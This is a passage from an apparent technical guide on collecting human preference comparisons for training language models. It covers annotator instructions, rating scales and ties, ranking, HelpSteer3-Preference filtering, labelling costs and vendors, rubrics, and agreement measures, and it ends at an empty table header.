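A team that uses annotators can decide what the prompts cover. *Llama 2* reports that Meta asked its annotators for fairly simple prompts at first and for harder ones as the model improved. But users adapt their prompts to the model they have. The multilingual prompts in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset come from conversations with ChatGPT before April 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that people kept their questions easy because models were weak in their languages. Easy prompts tend to get responses of similar quality, which are hard to tell apart.

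A team training its own model will normally want on-policy pairs, but two samples from one model can be nearly identical. Meta therefore drew each pair from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At one stage, Bai and colleagues usually generated 16 candidates and used an early reward model to pick which ones annotators saw, so that annotators compared better text. Later they ran several versions of the policy at once, so the same labels also showed which version annotators preferred.

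If the model is weak in some subject, its responses may give annotators little worth comparing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two specialist models that Meta built partly for this reason. Meta continued pre-training one on a trillion tokens, over 85% of them code, and the other on a mix that was 90% multilingual. It then used them to collect human annotations for code and for languages other than English. The specialists' responses aren't quite what the main model would write, so the method gives up some on-policy accuracy to get better responses.

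### Instructions and annotators

Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers very light instructions and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work.

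Longer instructions can settle what to do when criteria conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, then told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one OpenAI used to judge the result. OpenAI knew about this mismatch and left it to later work, but a project could easily create one by accident if different people write the two sets of instructions.

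The alternative is to collect a separate label for each criterion. Meta and Anthropic both separated helpfulness from safety. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on comparing conversations with AI agents, annotators judge each pair on one named criterion and ignore everything else, so a conversation in which the agent fails at its task can still win. Clear instructions are easier to write for one criterion, but someone still has to decide later how much each criterion counts.

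It also matters whether workers are asked to choose the better or the worse response. When Anthropic's workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful response, so those conversations tended to get worse as they went on. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others mostly have people choose the better response.

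OpenAI gave candidate annotators a screening test and hired about 40 contractors. Among other things, the test compared candidates' rankings and judgements of sensitive content with those of OpenAI's researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Anthropic used a quicker method. It reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of its early data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. It assumed that people who write well also judge well, which looks doubtful because workers and researchers later agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

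Anthropic also hired through two platforms, Upwork and Mechanical Turk. It found that careful work was easier to encourage on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

### Scales, ties and written reasons

In the simplest interface, annotators see two responses and choose the better one. Most large projects also ask them how much better it is. Lambert describes Anthropic's interface as using an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Meta asked annotators to choose a response and then pick one of four levels to show how strongly they preferred it.

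Developers can use the strength $m$ in the reward model's loss. With $\Delta$ for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the two main ways are

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

One way to use the strength of a preference is to train the reward model to leave a wider gap in score when the preference is stronger. Meta used this method, and it raised the helpfulness reward model's accuracy from 62.5% to about 63%. With larger gaps, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and fell slightly on the closest ones. Another method counts a "much better" pair as much as three "slightly better" pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods on the same data. On RewardBench, the model trained with Meta's method scored 91.5%, the same as one trained without preference strength, while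 the model trained with the other method scored 92.7%.

These gains are small, but strength labels also let a team remove doubtful pairs afterwards. Bai and colleagues used them only for this, dropping every comparison marked with the weakest preference on the scale and treating the rest as plain choices.

Projects differ on whether to allow ties. OpenAI encouraged them when two responses seemed equally good. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not allow them because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. A forced choice makes more sense when several people judge each pair, since their labels will tend to cancel out if there is no real difference. With only one annotator, a forced choice between equal responses produces a random label that looks like a real preference.

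Most teams discard ties. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removes them on the grounds that a tie gives no valid preference signal. The standard loss can't use a tie because it needs a winner, but under the Bradley–Terry model a tie suggests that the two responses have similar rewards.

NVIDIA told annotators to choose "neither response is valid" only when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Lambert notes that models can still learn from a pair of wrong answers if the label is good, so the option mainly helps avoid careless labels on hopeless pairs.

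It also helps to record strength of preference separately from confidence. An annotator can be certain that one response is slightly better, or suspect that one is much better without being able to check. Meta's lowest category, "negligibly better / unsure", mixes the two. Annotators using the *PADMÉ* interface choose a side and then mark their confidence as 0, 50 or 100, where 0 means a guess.

| Project | What annotators could choose | What happened to close calls |
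|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | One of eight points between A and B | The team dropped the weakest preferences |
| InstructGPT | A ranking, with ties allowed | OpenAI dropped ties |
| *Llama 2* | A or B, then one of four strengths | Meta kept them, with a small or zero margin |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | A or B at three strengths, or neither valid | NVIDIA dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero |
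| *PADMÉ* | A or B, then one of three confidence levels | Annotators marked them as guesses |

Some projects also collect a score for each response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both scores and comparisons for the same pairs, and found that scores miss some preferences. When both responses had the same helpfulness score out of five, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Bradley–Terry reward models also performed worse when trained on preferences derived from scores than on preferences people gave directly. But a reward model trained to predict the scores still reached 93.0% on RewardBench, and training it further on the comparisons raised this to 93.7%.

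Written reasons take more of an annotator's time, and so far they haven't helped much as training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write a justification before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for the same kind of model trained to give only the answer. But written reasons show what annotators are rewarding. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 49% of the reasons contain words associated with correctness, rising to 62% for science and mathematics, and 31% mention length or detail. If a team finds that its annotators mostly praise formatting, it can change the instructions before buying more labels.

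### Conversations and who should judge them

Single-turn data are easier to collect than conversations because a team can generate all the responses in advance and send them to annotators as a file. Conversations are closer to how people use assistants, but they can require a model that replies while the annotator waits. When Anthropic added slower models to its chat interface, workers could do less in an hour, so the company raised their pay.

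A cheaper method is to take an existing conversation and ask for a preference only on the last reply. In training, developers then treat everything before that reply as one long prompt. They can do the same with every turn of a live conversation, although Lambert warns that this needs care to avoid biasing the data. For Llama 3, Meta found it largely impractical to have people annotate examples with very long contexts, because reading them was slow and tedious, so it relied mostly on synthetic data for those examples.

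In live conversations, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with raising the question of whether this is wise. The writer knows what the request meant, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what a customer wanted and skip the prompt if it was too unclear. But someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the response that agrees with it, and a model trained on such labels can learn to flatter. Having a second person judge would reduce that risk but make live multi-turn collection impractical.

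Public voting sites are the clearest example of people judging answers to their own prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users in the site's first nine months or so. Users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so nobody could train or check each user, and researchers have to filter the votes instead. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons from the same voting site, in which users asked two anonymous models to build a website and voted for the one they preferred. The team kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the generated websites. It also removed ties, websites that failed to build, and pairs that differed in less than 5% of their characters.

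Nobody seems to have measured how much the choice of judge changes the labels. A project that lets writers judge could measure this by also giving a few hundred of its pairs to other annotators. It could then read the cases where they disagree with the writer, particularly on prompts that contain an opinion.

### Ranking several responses at once

A team can show annotators $K$ responses instead of two and ask for a ranking, which produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. OpenAI used four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Annotators first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, then dragged the responses into order.

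Annotators who rank nine responses together read the prompt and each response only once. To judge the same 36 pairs separately, they would have to read 72 responses.

The 36 pairs provide less information than 36 separate judgements would, partly because many of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking puts A above C without anyone comparing them. The errors are also connected, since an annotator who overlooks a false claim in one response and ranks that response first gets all eight of its pairs wrong.

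The overlap also explains why shuffling the pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. Each response appeared in up to eight of them, so one pass over the data was more like eight. When OpenAI kept a prompt's pairs together, it also averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The sum runs over all the pairs from prompt $x$. Dividing by their number gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four. The reward model also scores each response only once, which saves computation. NVIDIA saw a milder version of the same effect in *HelpSteer3* (2025), where each good edit of a response appeared in two pairs. Putting both pairs in the same training step slightly improved the reward model.

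Ranking works best when responses are short and the prompt takes a long time to read, as in summarisation. With long responses, people have to remember a lot, and reading nine replies at every turn of a live conversation would be very slow.

### HelpSteer3-Preference as a worked example

HelpSteer3-Preference is a useful example because NVIDIA published both the data and the full instructions. It has four parts:

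| Part | Source of prompts | Annotators | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | WildChat | Recruited by Scale AI | 18,638 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | WildChat | Scale AI, with a relevant degree | 4,918 |
| Code | ShareGPT | Scale AI, with software engineering experience | 8,857 |
| Multilingual | ShareGPT | Recruited by Translated, fluent in the language | 8,063 |

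WildChat and ShareGPT are public collections of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues sampled from WildChat by topic and complexity and from ShareGPT by language. The samples covered 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. They generated two responses to each prompt, each with a different model from a pool of 17 whose licences or agreements allowed commercial use.

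For the same reason, they didn't want any text written by ChatGPT in the dataset. Many prompts were the last message in a longer conversation, so they had the 17 models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. The user's next message might then respond to something the assistant no longer said. The team read about a hundred of these conversations and found that this rarely caused a problem.

Annotators first screened each prompt. They skipped prompts that contained personal information, needed facts from after July 2024, asked for something the models couldn't do, such as opening a link, or requested unsafe content. They also skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The dataset therefore contains almost no human judgements on those subjects, and anyone who needs them to train a reward model will have to collect their own.

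Next, the annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then gave a preference and a reason of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use a language model. NVIDIA told them to base the preference on helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to consider length and complexity only if everything else was equal. If two responses tied, they were to choose the shorter one. Without that rule, the reward model might have learned whatever habit annotators used to break ties.

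The instructions also explain how to weigh errors. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response, despite its having more mistakes, because it answers the question correctly.

The three to five people who judged each pair worked independently, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues then filtered the results as follows:

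1. Remove the pair if anyone marked both responses as invalid.
2. Keep the three labels closest to one another.
3. Remove the pair if those three span more than 2 points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Leave the pair out of reward-model training if the result is 0.

Suppose four people give −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is removed. If the three labels are instead −1, −1 and 1, the pair passes step 3, but their average rounds to 0, so the pair stays in the published dataset but isn't used for training.

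Steps 2 to 5 let a pair reach training only if its three closest labels all favour the same response. This is because labels favouring opposite responses are always at least 2 points apart, and if they are exactly 2 apart they must be −1 and 1, which average to 0 after rounding.

This removes a lot of noise, but it can also hide real disagreement. If five people give −3, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the rule keeps the three 1s and records a slight preference for the second response, although two people clearly preferred the first. NVIDIA dropped outliers because they usually turned out to be mistakes, as when one person finds a response only slightly helpful and four find it perfect, but when two people out of five disagree with the rest, their ratings are harder to dismiss as mistakes.

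Filtering also reduces the number of usable comparisons. For the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA removed 10% of tasks at step 3 and 22% of the rest at step 5, leaving 7,118 pairs, or about 70%. The 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference still include those whose preference scores average to 0, so fewer are available for training. Strict filters can also remove the most difficult prompts. This happened with a different kind of data for Llama 3, when Meta kept only coding examples that received full marks from a model judge. Benchmark scores fell until Meta revised some of the hardest examples and put them back.

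The choice of vendor can also affect the final labels. In the three parts that Scale AI handled, annotators most often judged one response "better" than the other. In the multilingual part, handled by Translated, ratings clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that either the vendors trained annotators differently or the older ShareGPT prompts were easier. The vendor is the likelier explanation, because the code prompts also came from ShareGPT and their ratings followed the Scale AI pattern. A team using two vendors can check for such a difference cheaply by sending both the same few hundred pairs.

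### Why collection runs in rounds

On-policy comparisons can't be collected until the model that writes the responses exists. Meta therefore collected new comparisons before each round of training, using the latest Llama 2 chat model.

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and more than half of the total came from the final four. Batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators and because experienced ones worked faster. The average example also grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because Meta asked for more multi-turn conversations.

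As the model improved, annotators found it harder to choose between responses. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Individual comparisons were probably less reliable in later batches, but only those batches covered the latest version of the model. Planners who assume that every batch will take the same time and yield the same share of usable labels will therefore be too optimistic about the last ones.

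Rounds also let a team correct mistakes. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, in which batches arrive weekly for six weeks. Before work starts, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor schedules its annotators, often weeks ahead for subjects such as mathematics and coding. The first batches are mainly for calibration, and the team expects to throw out a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

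### When the training pipeline is not ready

That schedule works only if the team can train on each batch as it arrives. Within a few days, the team has to load the data, train a reward model or run DPO, evaluate the new policy, tell the vendor what to change, and put the improved model online to write the next responses.

Suppose a team signs the contract before it is ready to process the data, train a model on it and evaluate the result. When the first batch arrives, engineers spend a week converting it to the right format. Meanwhile, annotators continue with the same instructions, so any misunderstanding carries over into the second and third batches. When the team finally trains a model, its evaluations may not be good enough to show whether the data helped. With no better model to offer, the team has annotators spend the last weeks of the contract judging responses from one it has little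 confidence in.

Lambert says first-time buyers can easily end up in this position. They may be unable to postpone the remaining batches because the vendor has already assigned its people, and data stored for later becomes less relevant as the model changes. He thinks teams have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

A team can avoid much of this by rehearsing the cycle before it signs a contract. It could train on a few thousand comparisons from a public dataset, evaluate the result, put the new model behind the annotation interface, and have its own staff label a small batch. If the cycle takes three weeks, the team isn't ready for weekly deliveries and should fix the slow steps first or negotiate longer gaps between batches.

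## What a comparison costs and why the supply is short

Before signing with a data vendor, a team needs to know what one usable comparison will cost. The cost is far more than an annotator's pay for the time spent on one judgement, because several people may label each pair, the vendor adds its own charge, and the team also pays for pairs it later discards.

### The cost of one usable comparison

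These costs multiply:

$$C=\frac{w\,t}{60}\times k\times\frac{1+m}{1-d}.$$

Here $w$ is the annotator's hourly pay, $t$ the minutes per label, $k$ the number of labels per pair, $m$ the vendor's markup on pay, and $d$ the share of pairs the team discards. Dividing by $1-d$ spreads the cost of the discarded pairs over the rest.

The two budgets below use illustrative figures. The general project covers everyday requests that any careful reader can judge, and the expert project covers work that needs a specialist.

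| | General project | Expert project |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $30 | $150 |
| Minutes per label | 3 | 15 |
| Pay for one label | $1.50 | $37.50 |
| Pay for three labels | $4.50 | $112.50 |
| With a 50% vendor markup | $6.75 | $168.75 |
| After discarding 20% of pairs | $8.44 | $210.94 |
| 50,000 usable comparisons | About $422,000 | About $10.5 million |

An expert comparison costs 25 times as much as a general one because the pay rate is five times as high and the work takes five times as long. Collecting one label per pair instead of three would lower the cost of a general comparison from $8.44 to $2.81, but the labels would be less reliable. The discard rate affects the cost less unless it is high. NVIDIA's filters removed about 30% of the pairs collected for HelpSteer2-Preference, and at that rate a general comparison would cost $9.64 instead of $8.44. Discarding half the pairs would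 raise the cost to $13.50.

The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as pay for the researchers who write the instructions and the engineers who run the labelling interface. If these come to $100,000, they add $2 to each of 50,000 comparisons but $20 to each of 5,000, so a pilot looks expensive per comparison even when it saves money overall.

Additional comparisons also bring diminishing returns. If each doubling added about one percentage point of reward-model accuracy, as it did for Bai and colleagues, the point gained by going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 would cost about $422,000 in the general project and $10.5 million in the expert project.

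### How long a judgement takes

Three minutes is a cautious assumption for short conversations. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators making 4,200 judgements on pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data. Judgements of harmlessness took 56 seconds on average (median 48), and judgements of helpfulness took 57 seconds (median 47).

At that speed, the general comparison would cost about $2.70. Most projects should plan for more, because these conversations had only three to five turns and annotators only had to choose A, B or neutral. The team also subtracted every pause longer than 30 seconds, but a vendor that pays by the hour has to pay for those pauses.

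Collecting reasons takes much longer than collecting labels. After judging, the same annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their thinking aloud, which took another 275 seconds per pair for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness. Adding that time to the three minutes assumed for the general project would raise the cost of a comparison from $8.44 to between $21.30 and $22.90.

The explanations had some value. The researchers gave a language model examples of one annotator's past judgements and had it predict that person's judgements on new pairs. Adding the spoken reasons to the examples raised accuracy by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness, but the same money would have bought about six times as many plain labels. He and colleagues suggest collecting reasons where accuracy about individuals matters most, as in safety or fairness audits. A project that only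 needs training data will probably do better with plain labels and a small sample of reasons.

Their results also suggest that a 20% discard rate may be too low. Annotators chose "neutral" in 31% of helpfulness judgements and 44% of harmlessness judgements. A team that collects one label per pair and drops the ties could lose that share of its comparisons before applying any other filter.

### What annotators earn and what vendors add

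Pay for expert work varies so widely that the $150 hourly rate in the expert budget could easily be wrong by a factor of two. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board compiles from vendors' listings, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. With the other assumptions unchanged, an expert comparison would cost $127 at $90 an hour and $563 at $400.

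A few people earn even more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates. Rates are also high outside the licensed professions. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* discusses why Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, pays poets $150 an hour.

Annotators' pay depends as much on the vendor as on the subject. AITraining.jobs compared platforms' rates for roles open to US residents and found that, in a typical category of work, the highest-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the lowest. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These categories are broad, so part of the gap must come from differences in the jobs. Even so, two vendors that offer "finance experts" may be supplying very different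 people, and a buyer should ask what the annotators will earn before comparing quotes.

Advertised rates also differ from average earnings. Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, while the company's website gave an average of $86.

The 50% markup in the budgets is close to what Mercor charges. The company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Information. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A margin of $g$ corresponds to a markup of $g/(1-g)$, so the markup rose from about 37% to 49%.

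Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would mean markups of 85% and 127%. At a 127% markup, the general comparison would cost $12.78. But the forecast depends partly on Mercor changing what it sells, so the price of comparisons may rise by less.

On these assumptions, the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as small would buy about 59,000 general comparisons or 2,400 expert ones. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so the price of a pilot is a poor guide to the price of the full order.

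### Does human data cost more than compute?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated the 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared it with the total reported compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The estimated revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

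That ratio doesn't show what developers spend on comparisons. Labelling companies also sell written answers, evaluations and tasks with checkable solutions, and they don't separate these from preference data in their accounts. Their revenue also excludes what developers spend on their own annotators.

A bigger problem is that the compute figure covers only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang state in a footnote. It leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs. OpenAI's total was much higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, estimates from press reports that the company's 2024 costs were $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute spread over several years.

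Bloomberg put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, and Forbes put Surge AI's at about $1.2 billion. Together, the two companies earned less from all their customers than OpenAI alone spent on training compute. If we count all training compute and not just final runs, human data was clearly the smaller expense for the industry in 2024.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, which can't be right for the industry as a whole. Scale and Surge earned about $2.1 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would imply that all labelling companies together earned only about $24 million in 2023. The post attributes most of the growth to Mercor, but Sacra, a private research firm, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, which is too little to have driven the total.

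Estimates for later years are rough, but they point the same way:

- **2025.** *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, gives investors' and insiders' estimates of over $10 billion in spending on data by AI developers, mostly from about five companies. It warns that no good statistics exist. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development that year, according to audited figures that the Financial Times obtained and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) summarised. That sum isn't all compute, but it comes from only one developer.
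- **2026.** willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts spending at roughly $7 billion a year across outside vendors, not counting developers' internal work. OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models, The Decoder reports.

The $7 billion may already be too low. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models. Sacra estimated that the company's annualised gross revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors, so it is a fair measure of what customers spend.

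The essay also forecasts more than $100 billion a year in data spending by 2030, which would require about 14-fold growth in four years. Its main argument is that data matters as much as compute and so should get a similar budget, but developers might instead find ways to need less human data.

For a small project, labels can cost more than compute. Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per label. They estimate that the 600 annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would cost about $60,000, or 167 times the $360 spent on compute to train it. MiniMax-M1's 140,000 training samples would cost $14 million, compared with about $500,000 for compute. They point out that the labels would still cost more than the compute at $10 each. But a developer who generates the samples with another model pays far less, so these ratios apply only to teams that hire people.

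At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' larger summariser would cost about $23,000, while 50,000 comparisons at general-project rates would cost 18 times as much. Labels are therefore likely to take up most of the budget for a team adapting an existing model, but not for a lab training a new frontier model.

### Why a larger budget may not be enough

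The number of experts a vendor lists is a poor guide to how many are available. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network. But *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Star, reports that Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Those contractors are about 0.6% of the network, and they earn an average of about $133 a day each. At the average hourly rate of $86 that Mercor gave earlier in the year, that is about an hour and a half of work, so for most of them this is probably a side job.

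Finding the right people has also become harder. Chirag Mahapatra, a Mercor vice president, told 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data companies, that being good at Python is no longer enough for some projects. Mercor also needs to see how an engineer connects tools inside a customer-management system. Mercor estimates that the leading labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, though it sells data and therefore has an interest in a low figure.

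Irregular work makes it harder to keep good annotators. The Verge and New York Magazine's feature *You Could Be Next*, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer it calls Katya. Mercor hired her for a project with several hundred people, paused it two days after she started, and then cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the training call. When a vendor breaks up a team this way, it loses people who had learned one customer's instructions, and the next customer has to pay for calibration again.

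Vendors can organise only so many annotators at once, and Lambert says they favour large orders and well-known customers, which puts new buyers at a disadvantage. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action. A vendor can also become unusable for reasons unrelated to its annotators. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed by late July, according to the Wired reporting that 茄子 cites. A project that lost its only vendor would have to train new annotators in the middle of a collection round.

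#### Data that loses value

Because comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, a team has to keep buying them. If it starts with 50,000 general comparisons and replaces 30% of them in each of three later rounds, it buys 95,000 in total, and the budget rises from $422,000 to about $802,000. Lambert notes that this is less of a problem for human-written answers, since developers train a base model on them directly and don't need them to match its current outputs.

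The need for on-policy data also stops buyers from sharing costs. 硅星人 reports that vendors sell some datasets exclusively to one lab and others to several labs, which split the cost of the experts' time. Several labs can use the same legal task, but comparisons between one lab's own responses are worth much less to its competitors, so that lab has to pay the full cost.

#### Little open human data

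Few projects can avoid these costs by using someone else's data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid publishing the data, and Advisor Perspectives reports that contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

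An openly released dataset can save other teams a lot of money. Making another dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $680,000 at general-project rates, and more at specialist rates, if each label, with its scores and written reason, took six minutes. Many new teams skip human collection and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

### From comparisons to rubrics and practice tasks

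Much of the recent growth in spending seems to have come from human data other than preference comparisons. Mahapatra described the change to 硅星人. Annotators once sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs, then moved on to picking the best of several answers from a language model. Mercor now hires mathematics olympiad medallists and people with doctorates from leading universities to write out solutions and set the criteria for grading them.

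*You Could Be Next* reports that models trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Coding was an exception, because a computer can run a program and check the result, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

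The result is a *rubric*, a list of criteria a good answer must meet. Katya and her colleagues wrote requests a user might make, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Some have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than a hundred. ExpertEval, a collection of 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases from the Chinese company UniPat, averages about 22 criteria per case.

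A rubric costs more than a comparison, but a developer can reuse it more. If a specialist spends three hours on a task and its rubric, the finished task costs $844 at the expert project's pay, markup and discard rate, as much as four expert comparisons. An automated grader can then apply the rubric to any number of responses to that request, including those from later models, so it stays useful longer than a comparison. But a rubric covers only one request and only the qualities its writer thought to list, while an annotator comparing two answers can react to a fault that nobody anticipated.

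Vendors also build *environments*, simulated workplaces where a model can practise a task. In one example from 硅星人, a manager says only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone. To test a model on this request, the vendor has to create a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that change correctly when the model sends an email. The model must use them to work out whom the manager wants to meet and when. The vendor also needs a way to check the result, which may again be an expert's rubric.

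The extra work raises the price. People in the Chinese industry quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions. A record of a complete piece of work can cost around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). A specialist's comparison at $211 falls within the first range, so comparisons may no longer be clearly cheaper for a buyer who needs experts.

The vendors' plans fit this account. Foody says Mercor's $750 million in new funding will go towards evaluations, post-training and environments. The company has also bought Deeptune, which spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. willdepue also describes a market moving from unskilled labelling towards expert workflows and live environments, even as revenue rises.

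None of this shows how much developers still spend on comparisons. The companies that describe the shift are mostly selling the new products, and none of them publishes revenue by type of data. People also still do the older kind of work. In her second job, Katya assessed chatbots' conversations with users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Because total spending is growing so fast, spending on comparisons could hold steady or rise even as its share of the market shrinks.

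Buyers of expert comparisons now compete with these other projects for the same people. A lawyer who can earn $400 an hour writing rubrics is unlikely to judge pairs of contracts for $150. Buyers have also become more careful. According to 硅星人, Chinese model developers have begun to calculate the return on each purchase by training with and without the new data, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

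## Measuring and repairing label quality

A careful judgement and a guess look the same in a data file. A team can estimate how much noise its labels contain by giving some pairs to two or more annotators and checking how often their labels match, but this can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators make.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Two people tossing coins between A and B would agree half the time, so 50% is no achievement. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

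$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If both annotators pick A half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

Kappa also depends on how lopsided the labels are. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most comparisons. If both annotators prefer the same model in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Reporting both numbers therefore makes sense.

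Common variants include Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which handle more than two annotators, and quadratic-weighted kappa, which is for graded scales. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of −3 and 3 count nine times as much as ratings of −1 and 1.

Agreement tends to be lowest on matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and their agreement was barely above chance. Agreement was higher in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where annotators compared responses in dementia-care conversations. It was higher still in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where three people used a fixed protocol to compare reasoning paths and gave identical labels on 70 of 100 pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues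 (2024) used every annotator's label to calculate agreement on everyday requests to an assistant in two open datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

| Source | What annotators judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
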